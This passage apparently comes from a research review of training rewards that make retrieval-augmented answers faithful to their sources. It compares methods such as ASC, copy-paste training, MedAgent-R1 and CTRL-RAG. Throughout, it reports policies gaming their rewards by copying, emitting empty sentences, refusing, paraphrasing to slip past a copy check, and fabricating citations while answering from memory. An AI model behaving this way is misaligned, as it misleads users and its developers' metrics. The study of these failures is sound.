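| Training | Authored sentences with errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals |
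|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28% | 97 | 28% | 5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27% | 83 | 32% | 23% |
| With copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6% | 29 | 82% | 80% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 31% | 92 | 26% | 12% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22% | 109 | 13% | 0.2% |

The sentence reward scores each sentence separately for support but omits the tests for copied and empty text. Training on it increased copying in all 20 combinations of model and test set, so scoring by sentence isn't enough to prevent copying.

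The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate because the policy writes almost nothing. ASC has the next lowest and is the only method here that increases the number of supported authored sentences. Across the 20 combinations, ASC cut the error rate by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. Its support reward averaged 90.6% across these combinations, compared with 92.7% for GRPO with a KL penalty, so a developer choosing between the two by support reward would pick the worse method.

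Pham and colleagues count a method as taking a shortcut if copying, empty sentences or refusals rise by more than 3 points, or if answers shrink below 85% of their original length. By that rule, the three other methods took shortcuts in 55 of 60 cases and ASC in none. With a 10-point margin, the count for the other methods falls to 29 of 60. ASC's count stays at zero for every margin the researchers tried.

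The error rates come from Gemma-4-31B, a judge that was not used in training. A sentence counted as an error only when the judge rejected it with near certainty, so the rates are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how often each one errs. On human-labeled sentences, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 81%.

People also found fewer unsupported sentences after training, though the improvement was smaller than the judge measured. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they labeled one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B and one from its ASC version. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of ASC's, a reduction of a quarter. On the same model and test set, the share the judge found unsupported fell from 27.9% to 17.4%, a reduction of more than a third.

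The evidence that whole answers improved is weaker. Two judges compared ASC's answers with the starting models' and preferred ASC's 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, counting a tie as half. People preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the starting model's in 12, a difference that could be due to chance. The case for ASC is that it made authored sentences more reliable without making answers worse, which none of the other methods did in these comparisons.

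The earlier problems returned in Qwen3.5-9B when parts of ASC were removed. Without the copy test, the average copy share rose to 33%, above the untrained model's 28%. Without the test for empty sentences, the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions from experts, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. Giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage produced more supported sentences but also more errors on four of the five test sets.

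Replacing the graded credit with a yes/no credit raised the error rate on all five. Each increase was less than one point, and two runs of the full method differed by 1.1 points on ASQA, so this result is less certain. Still, grading seems to have helped, as it did for Roit and colleagues' summaries.

### Close paraphrases and missing answers

The copy test matches strings, so small edits can defeat it. The sentence "The Leeds plant cut 120 of its 900 jobs in March" has a copy share of 100%. Changing "plant" to "factory" and "its" to "the" leaves no verbatim run of five words, so the share drops to zero.

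The check accepted 91% of the authored sentences most similar to a sentence in the passages but 75% of the least similar ones, so training on it can push a policy toward such edits. Pham and colleagues looked for such gaming and found little. ASC wrote fewer near-copies than the starting model in 17 of 20 cases, and fewer of its authored sentences had a copy share just below the threshold. But training lasted only one pass over 3,689 questions, and a longer run or a more capable policy might lead to more gaming.

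ASC also discourages refusals, including correct ones. The judge found that the passages lacked the answer for 85% of the questions that the starting models declined. ASC answered most of those. Its authored sentences in these answers had an error rate of 5.5%, but the judge usually preferred the refusal, and ASC won 32% of the comparisons. An answer can contain only supported sentences and still fail to tell the user that the passages don't answer the question. This could be a serious fault in a system that looks up medical advice.

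### When copying is the better choice

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, train models to copy more from the source text as a defense against hallucination. They argue that copying avoids the risk of a faulty paraphrase and shows readers where a claim comes from. In RAGTruth's 839 questions, each answered by six models, the models that copied more made fewer unsupported claims.

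They first tried to increase copying through prompts. The strictest prompt makes a model select sentences from the source and only reorder them. A softer one has a model revise its answer using a reviewer model's feedback on copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency. The table shows how the prompts affected Mistral-7B's answers to RAGTruth questions. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and the study uses lower values as a sign of fluency.

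| Prompt | MiniCheck score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with attribution to the source | 69.6 | 19.5 |
| Select and reorder | 91.3 | 65.6 |
| Revise after feedback | 82.2 | 18.5 |

MiniCheck's scores rise as an answer overlaps more with its source, so they may overstate the gain. But the revised answers show that a model can copy more without its answers reading like a list of excerpts.

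Long and colleagues then used DPO to train models on answers to just 365 questions. They tested the models on FaithEval, where the passages contain deliberately false statements that the model should follow anyway. Their version of Llama-3-8B got 92.8% right, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method. Copying may not explain the whole gain. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval, though the researchers excluded these from the test. They also added the correct answer to the best copying response and wrong answers to the others, so the training directly taught the model which conclusions to draw. The method also worked on ConFiQA, a dataset it hadn't trained on, scoring 81–87% on three sets of false passages, against 74–81% for the best rival that hadn't trained on ConFiQA either.

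The two groups agree that copied sentences are better supported, and the human labels support this. They disagree about whether a system should copy. Long and colleagues are right to favor copying when the exact wording matters and one passage contains the answer, such as the dose on a drug label or a clause in a contract. A paraphrase adds risk there and saves the reader little. Copying is less suitable when a user wants an explanation in simpler words or when the answer has to combine several passages. Untrained Qwen3.5-9B had a copy share of 39% on ASQA but only 14% on ELI5, where the passages seldom contain a ready-made answer. For such questions, Pham and colleagues' approach is better.

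Pham and colleagues' results give reason to doubt their suggestion that an application that needs quotations can simply use the ordinary support reward. With plain GRPO, one model produced 14-word answers that often left out the requested facts, and another wrote "A film was made." A developer who wants quotations still has to test whether they answer the question, as Long and colleagues did when they filtered their training responses for relevance and fluency.

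Copying also reproduces any errors in the source. Long and colleagues warn of this risk, and support rewards share it.

### Correct answers with invented support

Some systems search for their own sources, and developers often train them only on whether the final answer is correct. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a medical agent this way, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The agent searches guidelines, drug information and research abstracts, lists claims with citations, and then answers. A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if the cited text doesn't imply it.

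| Training | Correct answers | Fabricated claims | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full reward without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

(Evidence completeness measures the overlap between the agent's claims and those that physicians listed, on a scale from 0 to 100.)

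The reward for correct answers raised accuracy by 5 points but nearly doubled the share of fabricated claims. To see whether the agent was using the text it retrieved, Chen, Zhang and Cai replaced that text with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by only 5 points for this agent, compared with 17 points for the one trained on the full reward. The first agent was apparently answering mostly from memory and adding citations that looked suitable.

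The full reward gives credit for a correct answer only if an entailment check accepts every claim:

R = correct × gate + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × relevance − 0.1 × searches

Each claim's score is the highest entailment probability from the texts it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, the answer passes the gate and "support" is the average score. Otherwise, the answer fails and "support" is −0.5. The first term is 1 for a correct answer that passes the gate and 0 otherwise. The last two terms reward relevant search results and discourage unnecessary searches.

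Without the two search terms, a correct answer with claims scoring 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 earns 1.45. If the third claim scores 0.40 instead, the reward drops to −0.25. A wrong answer with the original three scores earns 0.45, so the agent earns more for a wrong answer with well-supported claims than for a correct answer with one fabricated claim. In the table, removing the gate while keeping the support term raised fabrication from 4.7% to 12.8%.

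The strict rule could also push an agent to make fewer claims, because one false alarm removes all the credit for a correct answer. The rise in evidence completeness suggests that this didn't happen here. But the gate doesn't discourage copying, since a claim copied word for word from a cited abstract would pass. That may be a minor fault in a medical tool whose users want to check the evidence.

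Other work supports the finding that rewarding only correct answers can make the stated reasons less faithful. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that such rewards made unfaithful reasoning steps more common in small models. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examines Search-R1, a search agent trained this way. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, a judge found that the agent's reasoning made proper use of the retrieved text only 56% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show that training caused the problem, because there is no comparison with the agent before training. Adding rewards for faithful steps improved the agent's use of retrieved text by around 14% and raised accuracy.

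### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, do without a separate check. They measure how much more probable the policy itself finds an answer when it has the documents that support it. For an answer y of T tokens, they compute

E(y) = ln P(y | all documents) − ln P(y | all documents except one)

They leave out the supporting document whose removal lowers the probability most. The reward is E/√T if E is above 1, and zero otherwise. The calculation requires training data that identifies the supporting documents.

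With invented probabilities, the four Leeds summaries might score as follows:

| Output | Tokens | ln P with the article | ln P without it | E | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | −34 | −60 | 26 | 5.2 |
| B | 25 | −30 | −60 | 30 | 6.0 |
| C | 16 | −4 | −44 | 40 | 10.0 |
| D | 4 | −9 | −9.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The reward correctly scores the empty Output D low, because "The plant made changes" is about as probable without the article as with it. This is similar to ASC's test for empty sentences. But the reward should strongly favor Output C, since few things raise a sentence's probability as much as having its exact words in the prompt. Output A also scores fairly well. The article doesn't make the invented second round of cuts more probable, so those words add nothing to E, but the supported words around them still raise it.

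Longer answers can accumulate a larger E, and without the division by √T, the policy soon generated repetitive text up to the maximum length. Dividing by T instead kept the length from changing and slowed learning. Tan and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, and training collapsed within 20 steps at each one. They attribute the collapse to the penalty counteracting the increase in probability that the reward is meant to produce. They therefore trained without a KL penalty, which allows the policy to drift more.

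PRGB is a test that replaces facts with placeholders so that a model can't answer from memory. On it, the sentence-support reward beat a reward for correct answers in three of four comparisons, by up to 3.6 points, and tied it in the fourth. Multiplying the two rewards gave the best results in three of the four. These tests measure answer accuracy, so they don't show whether the policy adds unsupported details or copies more.

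*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a signal from inside the model. A small network estimates the risk of a false answer from the activity of selected attention heads, and the reward falls as that risk rises. On RAGTruth, the share of answers with unsupported claims was 3 to 11 points lower than with the strongest competing method. However, the network was trained on pairs of true and false answers, not supported and unsupported ones, so it might not assign a high risk to a true claim that the source doesn't mention.

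### Short, thin and irrelevant answers

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) split each answer into claims, checked them against web search results instead of a given source, and rewarded the share that were correct. The policy learned to give shorter, less detailed answers, as the summarizers had, because an answer with one claim scores as well as an answer with 50 if every claim is correct.

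Rewarding detail could also lead the model to give accurate, detailed answers that were mostly irrelevant. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Their final reward has three parts. With F correct claims out of T, it is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ × [1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, otherwise 0]

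The weight λ determines how many errors the reward tolerates in exchange for more detail. An answer with 10 correct claims out of 10 gets 0.91 from the first term, and one with 20 out of 25 gets 0.77. The second term favors the longer answer by 0.65λ, so if λ is above about 0.22, the answer with five wrong claims scores higher on these two terms combined. Setting λ too high therefore removes the incentive to say little but encourages the policy to add detail even when it introduces errors.

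With the weights that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose, the share of incorrect claims fell by an average of 23 percentage points across six test sets, and the number of correct claims rose by 23%. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's slightly more than half the time.

ASC scores each sentence separately, so it needs no weight to balance accuracy against detail. But none of its three tests checks whether a sentence answers the question. If the passages discussed immigration law, most of the reply about Leon Wildes could get full credit.
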